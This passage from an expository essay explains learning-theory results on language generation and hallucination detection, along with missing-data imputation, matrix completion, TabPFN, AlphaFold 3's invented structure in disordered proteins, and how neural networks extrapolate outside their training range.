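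This works because the hidden set eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier candidate that does not contain the whole hidden set drops out when a member it lacks appears. Once the hidden set is critical, every later critical candidate lies inside it, so that candidate's members are valid answers. The algorithm may keep moving to later candidates forever without determining which one is correct.

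However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the algorithm can produce errors early on by using a set that is too broad. Later, it may restrict itself to smaller and smaller parts of the hidden set, so that its answers are valid but may cover very little of that set.

### Checking a generator

A hallucination is an output that sounds plausible but is false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a version of Gold's game in which the hidden set contains all true statements. A detector receives true statements one by one and can also check whether a given model is able to output a particular statement. After finitely many steps, it must settle on the right answer to whether the model can output anything false.

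They prove that such a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner can identify that collection. One half of the proof is straightforward. Once a detector has identified the set of true statements, it can go through all possible statements in order and check whether each one the model can output is in that set. If the model can output a falsehood, the detector eventually finds it.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate set as if it were the output of a model, and selects the first one that both fits the data and passes the detector. The data eventually eliminate earlier candidates that lack some true statement. Positive examples cannot rule out candidates that contain all the true statements and some false ones, but the detector eventually rejects them.

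The half-lines show why some collections have no working detector. Consider a generator that can output every integer. It makes errors if the hidden set is a half-line, but not if the set is all integers. When the data run upwards from 0, the detector must eventually answer "it makes errors", because 0 might be the lowest member. The adversary then reveals −1, waits for the same answer again, reveals −2, and so on. If this never stops, the hidden set is all integers and the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often, even though producing valid integers from the same data is easy.

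Checking a single claim is much easier than checking a generator. To judge whether −7 belongs to the hidden set, the detector answers "no" until −7 appears and "yes" afterwards. If −7 is a member, it must eventually appear, and if it isn't, "no" was correct from the start. The same strategy works for any finite list of claims and for any collection, though a "no" always remains provisional. The impossibility therefore arises only for a generator with infinitely many possible outputs.

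Negative examples remove the difficulty. Suppose the adversary has to label every possible statement as true or false, one by one. The detector answers "no errors" until it meets a statement labelled "false" that the model can output. If the hidden set is the half-line from −3, the number −4 eventually appears with the label "not a member", which shows that the generator that outputs every integer makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this simple strategy works for every countable collection. As with the claim about copper, the answer "no errors" is always provisional, although an error is final once the detector has found it.

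Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which people mark some outputs as bad. The support is modest, because the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually gets a correct label, while real annotators label a tiny fraction and make mistakes. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

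### A result that seems to point the other way

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), contains a theorem that seems to contradict all this. According to its argument, generating valid statements is harder than classifying statements as valid or not. The theorem concerns a base model, a language model that has had its initial training but no post-training. If the training data contain no errors, then

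err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that the model's output is an error. V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The term err_iiv is the error rate on a test that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model serves as the classifier and accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

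Since the test is half valid statements and half errors, 2·err_iiv is the proportion of valid statements that the classifier rejects plus the proportion of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the proportion of errors accepted can't exceed the model's chance of producing one of them. The proportion of valid statements rejected is at most δ more than the model's chance of producing any rejected statement. At most |V| of those rejected statements are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so they contribute at most |V|/|E| to that chance. The rest is the model's chance of producing a rejected error. Adding the model's chances of producing accepted and rejected errors gives err, and rearranging gives the bound.

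For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong on 20 per cent of the test and δ is 0.01, the model must produce errors at least 38.7 per cent of the time. No pattern in the data separates true statements about birthdays from false ones. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The rule needs a lot of data, because their full formula subtracts about 12 percentage points from this minimum for a million training examples and about one point for a billion.

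A model can satisfy the theorem without making errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a model never states a falsehood if it always answers "I don't know" or only copies out error-free training text. The inequality allows for this through δ. The model that always declines to answer gives all its probability to one response that is rare in the training data, so its δ is close to 1. As a classifier, it rejects every other valid statement. The terms 2·err_iiv and δ are then equal and cancel, leaving a negative lower bound, which any error rate satisfies. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary initial training pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. They say many errors survive post-training because tests reward guessing.

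The two sets of results therefore compare different tasks. Kalai and colleagues consider a generator whose probabilities must roughly match the distribution of the training data, and a classifier tested on both valid statements and errors. The generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem can output any new member. The detector in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem must classify any output a model could produce, without being given examples of errors.

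Neither generating new members of an unknown set nor predicting which items belong to it is harder in general. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) shows that some collections of candidate sets allow generation but not prediction, even from labelled examples, and that others allow prediction but not generation. In a simple example of the first kind, each candidate set contains all the even numbers and a finite set of odd ones. A learner can always safely name a new even number, but knowing whether one odd number belongs doesn't help it predict whether the next one does.

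### Why breadth makes generation hard

The results are compatible because they differ in how much of the hidden set a generator has to cover. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call a generator consistent if, with enough data, it produces only new and valid strings. It has breadth if it can produce all the valid strings it hasn't seen. They show that if breadth isn't required, every countable collection has a consistent generator whose chance of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows.

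Requiring breadth as well makes the task impossible for every collection that a learner cannot identify. This holds for any generator if a program can decide whether a given string is among its possible outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this condition holds for generators that write one token at a time with finite computation for each, as today's language models do. With negative examples, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, and so does generation that has both consistency and breadth.

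Charikar and Pabbaraju drop the condition on the generator and ask for a weaker kind of coverage. From some point on, if the generator were left to run without further data, it must make only finitely many errors, and its outputs, together with everything it has already seen or produced, must cover the hidden set. The half-lines example shows that this is not always possible either. While the data run upwards from 0, the generator must eventually reach a point where it would output only finitely many numbers below 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and waits until the generator would output only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. If the process never ends, the hidden set is all integers, yet at each of these points the generator would miss infinitely many of them.

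This weaker kind of coverage is possible for some collections in which no learner can identify the hidden set. In another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples, the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. No finite amount of data can show that nothing is missing, so a learner cannot identify the hidden set. But a generator that lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers the whole set and makes at most one error. With the half-lines, by contrast, failing to identify the hidden set leads to infinitely many errors or omissions.

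A language model that keeps to the true statements it can safely make must decline many questions or repeat the same few answers. A user who wants a specific answer to every question needs breadth, which the theorem that generation is always possible does not guarantee.

### Many candidates and few facts

The theorems about limits allow any amount of data. With a fixed amount, the number of candidates matters, because some wrong ones will fit by luck. Suppose a program proposes 1,000,000 wrong rules and tests each against 10 known yes/no facts. If a wrong rule gets each fact right with probability one half, independently, it passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so about 977 wrong rules pass. If the correct rule is also on the list, picking at random from the rules that passed finds it about once in 978 tries.

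Producing a rule that fits is easy here, since a program that proposes rules at random would need about 1,024 attempts on average. Telling whether the rule is correct takes more facts. Each new fact halves the expected number of wrong rules that still fit, which is slightly under one with 20 facts and 0.03 with 25.

Real candidates are rarely as bad as random guesses. If each of a million wrong rules gets 90 per cent of facts right, about 349,000 of them pass ten tests, and it takes 132 facts to bring the expected number of survivors below one. Fewer facts are needed if they are chosen so that the candidates disagree on them. If each new fact could eliminate half of the remaining rules, 20 would be enough. But finding such a fact means working out what each surviving rule predicts, which is the difficulty Clairaut ran into.

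### From the models to practice

The same project can contain some problems that are harder to solve than to check and others that are harder to check than to solve. A chemist may search for years for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme, then confirm the answer with a laboratory test. She can claim in a moment that the molecule is harmless, but that claim covers every future patient, including people unlike any in the trials. Checking tends to be harder than producing when a claim covers endlessly many cases, when the data contain few examples labelled as failures, or when many wrong hypotheses fit the available facts. It also tends to be harder when the producer may choose which cases to answer but the checker has to judge them all. Experiments are needed to determine how large the difference in difficulty is for actual language models.

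Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection should be even harder in practice because their model simplifies the detector's task, but this is only partly convincing. Their detector does have unlimited computing power, error-free data, and statements that are each wholly true or false, and a real detector has none of these. But it must also meet an unusually strict standard, under which a language model counts as hallucinating if it could output one falsehood among infinitely many truths. The difficulty also depends on the list of candidates. If the list is finite, a learner can always identify the hidden set, so detection is possible from positive examples alone.

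In Gold's basic game, the learner also cannot ask questions. Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that if it can ask whether a string of its choice belongs to the hidden set, it can identify the set in many more collections. In the half-line game, it could ask about −1, −2, −3 and so on, guessing "all integers" until the first "no", which would show exactly where the half-line begins. Asking such questions is the step of the generate-and-check loop that ordinary training lacks.

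Most of these theorems assume that the learner remembers every example. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, remove that assumption and find that generation suffers least, coverage more and identification most. A generator that sees only the current example can still succeed for every countable collection if it may output an infinite set instead of a single string and no example repeats infinitely often. With 11 candidates, however, such a generator can guarantee covering at most 1/252 of the hidden set, even if it only has to reach that share again and again. Remembering recent examples, however many, doesn't raise this figure, because the adversary can fill the gaps between informative examples with uninformative ones. Remembering two examples of its own choice raises the guarantee to 1/70. Identification can fail with only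 three candidates if the learner remembers only its last guess.

In practice, people usually want to know how often a model is wrong, not whether it could ever be wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave a version of this question open for their setting. Ordinary statistics can bound a model's error rate, but only if a person or an instrument can label its outputs correctly. If the true error rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of finding no error in 299 independently sampled outputs would be below 5 per cent, so an error-free sample of that size is good evidence that the rate is lower. This conclusion applies only to the mixture of questions used to produce the sample.

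## Experiments that hide known data and test the filled-in values

An experimenter can test a gap-filling method by hiding some known values, having the method predict them, and comparing the predictions with the true values. This measures the method's error directly, but the result applies to real gaps only if the hidden values resemble the missing ones. Whether they do depends on why the missing values are missing.

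### Why values go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing values by their cause. Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any of the data, as when a laboratory drops a few samples. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. For example, older patients may skip a weigh-in more often, while heavy and light patients of the same age skip it equally often. Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among people with the same recorded values.

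*Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) writes the middle condition as

P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R | X_obs)

where R marks which values are present, X_obs stands for the recorded values and X_mis for the missing ones. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes it as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct conclusions.

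Suppose 50 people earn 30 thousand a year and 50 earn 70 thousand. All the lower earners answer a survey about income, but only half of the higher earners do. The 75 answers have a mean of 43.3 thousand, although the true mean is 50 thousand. Filling the 25 gaps with 43.3 thousand leaves the mean wrong and makes the estimate look more precise. If the 100 people are a sample from a larger population, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in the mean) is 2.2 thousand for the 75 real answers but 1.6 thousand for the filled table. It falls because the formula counts the 25 filled-in values as real answers, which increases the sample size and reduces the spread.

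Analysts can't detect the mistake from the answers alone, because a different population could have produced the same answers. For example, if the 25 people who didn't answer all earned 30, the true mean would be 40. Analysts can partly test whether values are missing completely at random, for instance by checking whether gaps are more common in some recorded groups. But as *Missing data and bias in physics education research* (2018) points out, distinguishing "missing at random" from "missing not at random" would require seeing the missing values.

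Hiding known answers doesn't help either. If an experimenter hides 15 of the 75 answers at random and fills each with the mean of the other 60, her errors will average zero over many repetitions. But the value filled into every real gap in this survey is off by 26.7 in the same direction.

Another column can solve the problem. Suppose the table also lists everyone's job, and the higher earners are all managers and the lower earners all clerks. The incomes are now missing at random, because among people with the same job, income no longer affects who answers. A program that fills each gap with the mean for that job enters 70 every time and gets the overall mean right.

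Rubin's method of multiple imputation deals with the false precision. A program fills in the table K times, drawing a different plausible value for each gap every time. The analyst computes the estimate and its variance from each copy, then averages the estimates. The total variance is

T = V̄ + (1 + 1/K)B

where V̄ is the average variance within the copies and B is the variance of the estimates between them. For the income survey without the job column, the program would fill about two thirds of the gaps with 30 and one third with 70, while allowing for uncertainty about those shares. With 20 copies, V̄ is about 3.6 and B about 1.2, so T is about 4.8 and the standard error returns to 2.2.

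The estimate would still centre on 43.3. When values are missing not at random, the analyst needs extra assumptions or a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under several assumptions about the missing values. The mean is 43.3 if a third of the people who didn't answer are higher earners, 45 if half are, and 50 if all are. The survey doesn't justify a narrower range.

### Matrix completion and masked prediction

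Matrix completion fills gaps in a large table on the assumption that a few patterns explain all of its entries. Suppose Ann rates two films 2 and 4 out of 10, while Ben rates the first film 3 and hasn't seen the second. If every person's ratings are a multiple of the same pattern, Ben's missing rating is 6, but without that assumption it could be any rating on the scale.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns that can produce every row by scaling and adding. The assumption that the rank is low is the inductive bias that makes recovery possible. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, only 9,975 independent numbers determine it.

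Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that a computer can recover most n × n tables of rank r exactly, with very high probability, from

m ≥ C n^1.2 r log n

entries chosen uniformly at random. C is a constant, and the rank must not be too large. Among all tables that agree with the known entries, their method picks the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. Minimising it is a convex problem, so a program can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, reduced the number of entries needed to the number of parameters that describe the table, multiplied by a squared logarithm.

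Recht's guarantee also requires incoherence, meaning that the patterns must not be concentrated in a few rows or columns. A table of zeros with a single 1 has rank one, but if the 1 is hidden, every visible entry is zero, so the method fills in zeros everywhere. With a tenth of the entries visible, this happens nine times in ten. The visible entries must also be selected at random, so the theorem doesn't apply to film ratings if people mostly rate films they expected to like.

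Neural networks can use masked prediction to learn a bias for filling gaps from examples. A program takes a complete sentence, such as "The doctor prescribed penicillin for the infection", and hides one word. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the hidden word, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty over many sentences. After training, a user can supply a sentence with a word that is actually missing and see the probability of each candidate.

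The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If "penicillin" fills the blank in 60 per cent of otherwise identical sentences, the best probability for it is 0.6. The choice of training examples and blanks therefore determines how the network fills gaps, as the low-rank assumption does in matrix completion. If every blank in training had an answer, the network has had no examples from which to learn that a gap may have no answer.

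### TabPFN, a network trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN applies masked prediction to whole tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program chooses a size and difficulty and draws a random causal diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which. It feeds random noise into the diagram and transforms it at each arrow, using functions such as small neural networks and decision trees. It then picks some points in the diagram as input columns and another as the target column, and hides the target in some rows. The network learns to predict the hidden targets from the rest of the table. Some tables also have gaps in their input columns, so the network also trains on incomplete inputs.

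A user then supplies a real table in which some rows have known targets, and TabPFN predicts the other targets in a single pass, without changing its weights. Conventional methods fit a new model to each table, but TabPFN has already learned a general procedure for learning from tables.

This kind of network is called a prior-fitted network, because it approximates Bayesian updating from a prior that the artificial tables define. The exact prediction would be

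p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the set of rows with known targets, x is a new row and y is its target. Each φ is a process that could have generated the table. This is the same averaging over hypotheses as in the number game, with the processes as the hypotheses. The network never lists the processes or computes the integral. But as Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show, reducing the logarithmic penalty on tables drawn from the prior pushes its output towards this average. In one of their experiments, a small network trained only on functions with a single sudden step predicted a smooth curve, as the formula requires, because many steps at different positions average out to a smooth curve.

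Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, repeatedly holding back a random tenth of each dataset. They scaled the scores on each dataset from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, so the scores are not accuracies. In classification, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. With both methods tuned, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. In regression, TabPFN's lead was smaller, at 0.923 to 0.872 with default settings. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed a combination of the strongest rival classifiers that had been tuned for four hours.

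Performance depends heavily on the prior. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) attributes these models' inductive biases almost entirely to hand-designed synthetic tasks, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) says a prior-fitted network works well to the extent that the real table resembles the artificial ones it was trained on.

If the prior leaves out the truth, more data can make predictions worse. Müller and colleagues show this with a Bayesian model that considers only two possible coins, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that does so 60 per cent of the time. The real coin is fair. Suppose the model starts with equal odds and half of the tosses come up heads. Each pair of one head and one tail then favours the 60 per cent coin by 8 to 7. After 10 tosses the odds are about 2 to 1, and the model's averaged prediction is 49.8 per cent heads, which is almost exactly right. After 100 tosses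 the odds are about 790 to 1, so the model is nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis and predicts 60 per cent heads.

This happens even when the Bayesian calculation is exact, and a network's approximation can add further errors. Müller and colleagues trained a small network on functions with a step up or down. Its predictions were close to the exact Bayesian answer when the data were probable under the prior, but when the data were improbable it based its predictions on the nearest known point. Another of their networks couldn't count identical examples. It gave the same prediction however many heads it saw, although the exact answer rises from 66 per cent after one head to about 95 per cent after twenty. TabPFN has a much broader prior than these small networks, so the experiments show how such a system can fail but don't measure how often TabPFN fails.

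### False structure in scans and proteins

A filled-in value can fit every measurement and still be wrong. Medical scanners compute images from measurements, and faster scans take fewer of them. Developers train reconstruction networks by hiding some of a full scan's measurements and comparing the network's image with the one made from all of them.

If a scanner measures only the row and column totals of a two-by-two-pixel image, different images can give the same measurements. All four totals are 1 if the top-left and bottom-right pixels have brightness 1 and the others 0, or if the top-right and bottom-left pixels are the bright ones. A network trained almost entirely on images of the first type would return that type in both cases. For a patient whose true image is the second type, it would erase two real spots and add two false ones, without contradicting any measurement. Real networks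 make both kinds of error. In 2020 the mathematician Vegard Antun and colleagues reported that a small change in the body, such as a tumour, could fail to appear in a network's reconstruction, and that tiny disturbances could produce severe false detail.

AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. It uses a method called diffusion, which starts from random positions and removes the noise in repeated steps. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that this produces sharp local detail even when the network is uncertain where the atoms are. The system can therefore invent plausible structure in disordered regions, which are parts of a protein that don't hold a stable shape. To reduce the problem, they added predictions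 from an earlier model to the training data, because that model usually drew disordered regions as long, extended loops.

AlphaFold 3 also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Abramson and colleagues say that invented structure typically gets very low confidence, and a review titled *AlphaFold 3* puts such scores well below 50. A user who checks the score would often get a warning, but some false structure comes with high confidence.

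*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 72 mostly disordered proteins with DisProt, a database of experimental evidence on disorder. It counted a residue as predicted to be ordered if its pLDDT, the model's confidence score, was above 70. The predictions disagreed with DisProt for 32 per cent of residues. The paper classed 22 per cent of residues as hallucinations, including ordered residues predicted to be disordered. The other 10 per cent were in regions that can fold under some conditions, so those predictions might be right in another setting. Changing the random seed made little difference to the confidence scores, so consistency between runs did not indicate accuracy.

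The study counts predicted structure as ordered only if its confidence score is above 70, so a false helix with a score of 40 counts as a correct prediction of disorder. The study therefore shows that confident errors exist, but it cannot show what share of false structures have high confidence scores.

*Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on proteins whose disorder annotations were not available when the methods were developed. On a set of 319 proteins, using low AlphaFold 3 confidence to predict disorder ranked 13th, two places below using low AlphaFold 2 confidence. The assessors examined the predicted structures and found that AlphaFold 3 often gave higher confidence scores to regions where AlphaFold 2 had been less confident.

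The predicted shape was more informative than the confidence score. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that stable regions tend to pack tightly, while disordered ones stay extended and exposed. A measure of exposure computed from AlphaFold 3's structures ranked fifth in the assessment. It gave a randomly chosen disordered residue a higher disorder score than a randomly chosen ordered one about 95 per cent of the time.

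Models that don't use diffusion can also invent structure. *Fold or flop* found that AlphaFold 2, one such model, tends to predict long helices in regions that experiments have shown to be disordered.

### When the hidden values are not like the missing ones

The experimental structures used to train AlphaFold have gaps too. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaFold/OpenFold prediction of experimentally unresolved proteins through novel metrics* (Díaz, Orschanski and colleagues, 2026) notes that flexible regions often give no interpretable signal in X-ray crystallography, so the published structure omits them. These coordinates are missing not at random, because the gaps fall where the protein has no fixed shape. A test that hides known coordinates can't sample these regions, so researchers need separate evidence such as DisProt. Díaz and colleagues also found that several versions of AlphaFold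 and related programs often had similar overall scores even though their predictions differed markedly in flexible or disordered regions, so an average over the whole protein can hide the disagreement.

Experimenters working with tables can often choose what to hide so that the test resembles real use. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people working with the same bank transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so she can test her model on a random selection of them. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions, so he should train his model on earlier ones and test it on later ones. If he selected them at random, the training data would include information from the period the model is supposed to predict, inflating its score. Similarly, a hospital that plans to use a model trained elsewhere needs a test that hides entire hospitals, because hiding random patients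 leaves other patients from the same hospital in the training data.

The paper compared 11 models on 142 datasets. It tested them on random rows, rows from a later period or whole groups held out from training, depending on each dataset's application. Pretrained tabular models did best on small datasets and on those with random test rows, and were competitive on later periods with up to 100,000 training rows. Conventional methods did better on held-out groups and on larger datasets. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, took part in the study, which makes the findings unfavourable to pretrained models more credible.

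Prior Labs' newer model has narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place overall on the same benchmark and on six others. Tuned conventional networks still led on the first benchmark's large datasets and on those where the tests hid whole groups or later periods. TabPFN-3.5 matched its best rival on the whole-group and later-period datasets when they had no more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs produced these results itself, and its procedure for whole-group tests differed slightly from the benchmark's.

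Once a model is in use, the true values are usually unavailable, so nobody can score its answers directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm that needs no true values for the new cases. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on some known cases while contradicting its earlier answers on the new ones. If the two sets of cases are alike, these aims conflict and errors on the known cases stay high. If those errors fall unusually low, the new cases probably differ from the known ones, and the alarm goes off.

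Across 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting shifts that harmed predictions. Its theory is weaker than these results because the proof covers only extreme shifts and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The alarm also relies on differences in the recorded inputs, so it wouldn't help with the income survey, where no recorded column distinguishes people who declined to answer from those who answered.

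## Experiments on neural networks outside their training range

Experimenters can generate data from a rule they choose, train a network on part of the range, and measure its errors on the rest. In such experiments, networks usually extrapolate in a regular pattern that depends on how they are built. Their predictions outside the training range are right only if the true rule happens to follow the same pattern there.

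### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant, the bias term (unrelated to inductive bias), to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, its graph is flat on one side of a point and a sloping line on the other. Adding many such graphs together gives a chain of straight segments. Training moves the bends to where the data curve, but a bend outside the training range would not improve the fit, so the last segment usually continues indefinitely.

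Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the example of a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the curve has height 9 and slope 6, so a network that fits it well leaves the training range close to the line

9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9

Extending the tangent to y = x² at x = 3 gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where it is 100. A real network usually does slightly worse, because its last straight segment cuts across the curve. If the last bend is at x = 2.5 and the segment meets the curve at both ends, its slope is 5.5 and the prediction at x = 10 is 47.5. More data from the same range doesn't fix this. When Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the bends were better placed, but none of those points lay beyond x = 3.

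A ReLU network's output consists of finitely many linear pieces, so in any direction it must eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost at once. Their theorem covers two-layer networks, idealised as infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight line always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in a network's predictions along a given direction. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

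Networks with other units extrapolate differently. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, so the sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, are flat on one side only. Fitting x² generally takes units facing both ways, so a GELU network's output grows roughly in a straight line in both directions. At x = 200, the GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

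Training several networks and measuring how far they disagree gives only a partial warning of extrapolation error. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained 100 ReLU networks on different random selections of points from x² between 0 and 1, and drew a band that contained 68 per cent of their predictions. The band widened quickly beyond 1, but the true curve left it at about x = 1.25. All the networks continued in straight lines, so the band reflected the differences in their slopes but not the error they shared. Rocha and colleagues report a similar problem with a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact formula could have determined the answers to 56.3 per cent of the distant test questions from the training data, yet groups of networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions.

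### When the continuation is right

The function |x| is −x to the left of zero and x to the right. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can extrapolate it with almost no error, because the function is made of straight segments and its only bend lies inside the training range. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight segments, but a network trained on only three of the teeth has no data on where the other bends are.

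With several inputs, the training data must also cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network converges to a linear rule everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin. Suppose, for example, that the rule is y = 2x and all the training inputs are positive. A single ReLU that outputs 2x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones fits the data perfectly, but at x = −5 it gives 0 instead of −10. Missing combinations of inputs cause the same problem. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the data has no examples in the direction "camel, no desert".

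Designers can extend the set of rules that a network extrapolates correctly by building in the right operation. Xu and colleagues tested this with shortest routes on a graph, which is a set of points joined by links of given lengths. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates each point's distance d from the start:

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the link from v to u]

Suppose a point has two neighbours, one 3 away from the start with a link of 4, and the other 5 away with a link of 1. The routes through them are 7 and 6 long, so the point's new distance is the minimum, 6. A graph neural network has a similar structure, since each point repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. If the designer makes the network combine this information by taking the minimum, its trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. If the network adds up the neighbours' contributions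 instead, as is more common, the trained parts have to imitate the minimum, which is nonlinear. In the experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths, while those that used sums did not. The choice mattered much less inside the training range.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. Extrapolation to unfamiliar masses and distances improved when they supplied the gravitational term (mass divided by squared distance, with a direction) as an input, even though the network already had the masses and positions needed to compute it. Similarly, Pastore and Carnini got much better extrapolation from a network that received x² along with x. In all of these cases, somebody who already knew the form of the answer supplied the bias, which is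 useful but doesn't help a network discover an unknown form.

### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0.5 gives the leading class a probability of

e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) = 62 per cent

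If a two-class ReLU network without bias terms scores one class 0.5 higher than the other, softmax gives that class a confidence of 62 per cent. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies every weighted sum by ten, and therefore both scores. The difference becomes 5 and the confidence rises to 99.3 per cent, even if the new input resembles nothing in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this also happens in networks with bias terms, which don't grow with the input. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions, and they say it is hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.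 Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that the input has to be larger to reach the same confidence. In a network without bias terms, dividing by 10 means it has to be ten times larger. Having the network abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence is high for these inputs.

The theorem describes how confident a classifier becomes, not whether it is wrong, and extreme confidence is sometimes justified. A classifier that learned to predict frost from temperatures between −10 and 10 degrees should be almost certain that there is no frost at 40 degrees. But one that learned to separate cats from dogs by length and weight will also become almost certain of one label when given a large enough animal, even if the animal is neither.

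Hein and colleagues showed that classifiers can avoid this problem if their scores depend on how close an input is to the training points, because the class probabilities then become nearly equal far from those points. They also retrained ordinary networks to give every class equal probability when shown random noise or noise slightly altered to provoke confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of image, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. However, the method relies on the developer being able to describe in advance what unfamiliar inputs might look like.

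### Drift towards a constant

Photographs can't be scaled up without limit, because every pixel has a maximum brightness, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to them. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of image and text networks often drift instead towards the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 10 per cent each for ten equally common classes. For a model trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average training value.

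"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments with networks trained on eight datasets and tested on changed inputs, such as sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. The size of each change was measured by training a separate model to tell the new inputs from the original ones. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs came, on average, to the constant guess that minimises loss on the training data. This held for three types of loss function and for both image and text networks.

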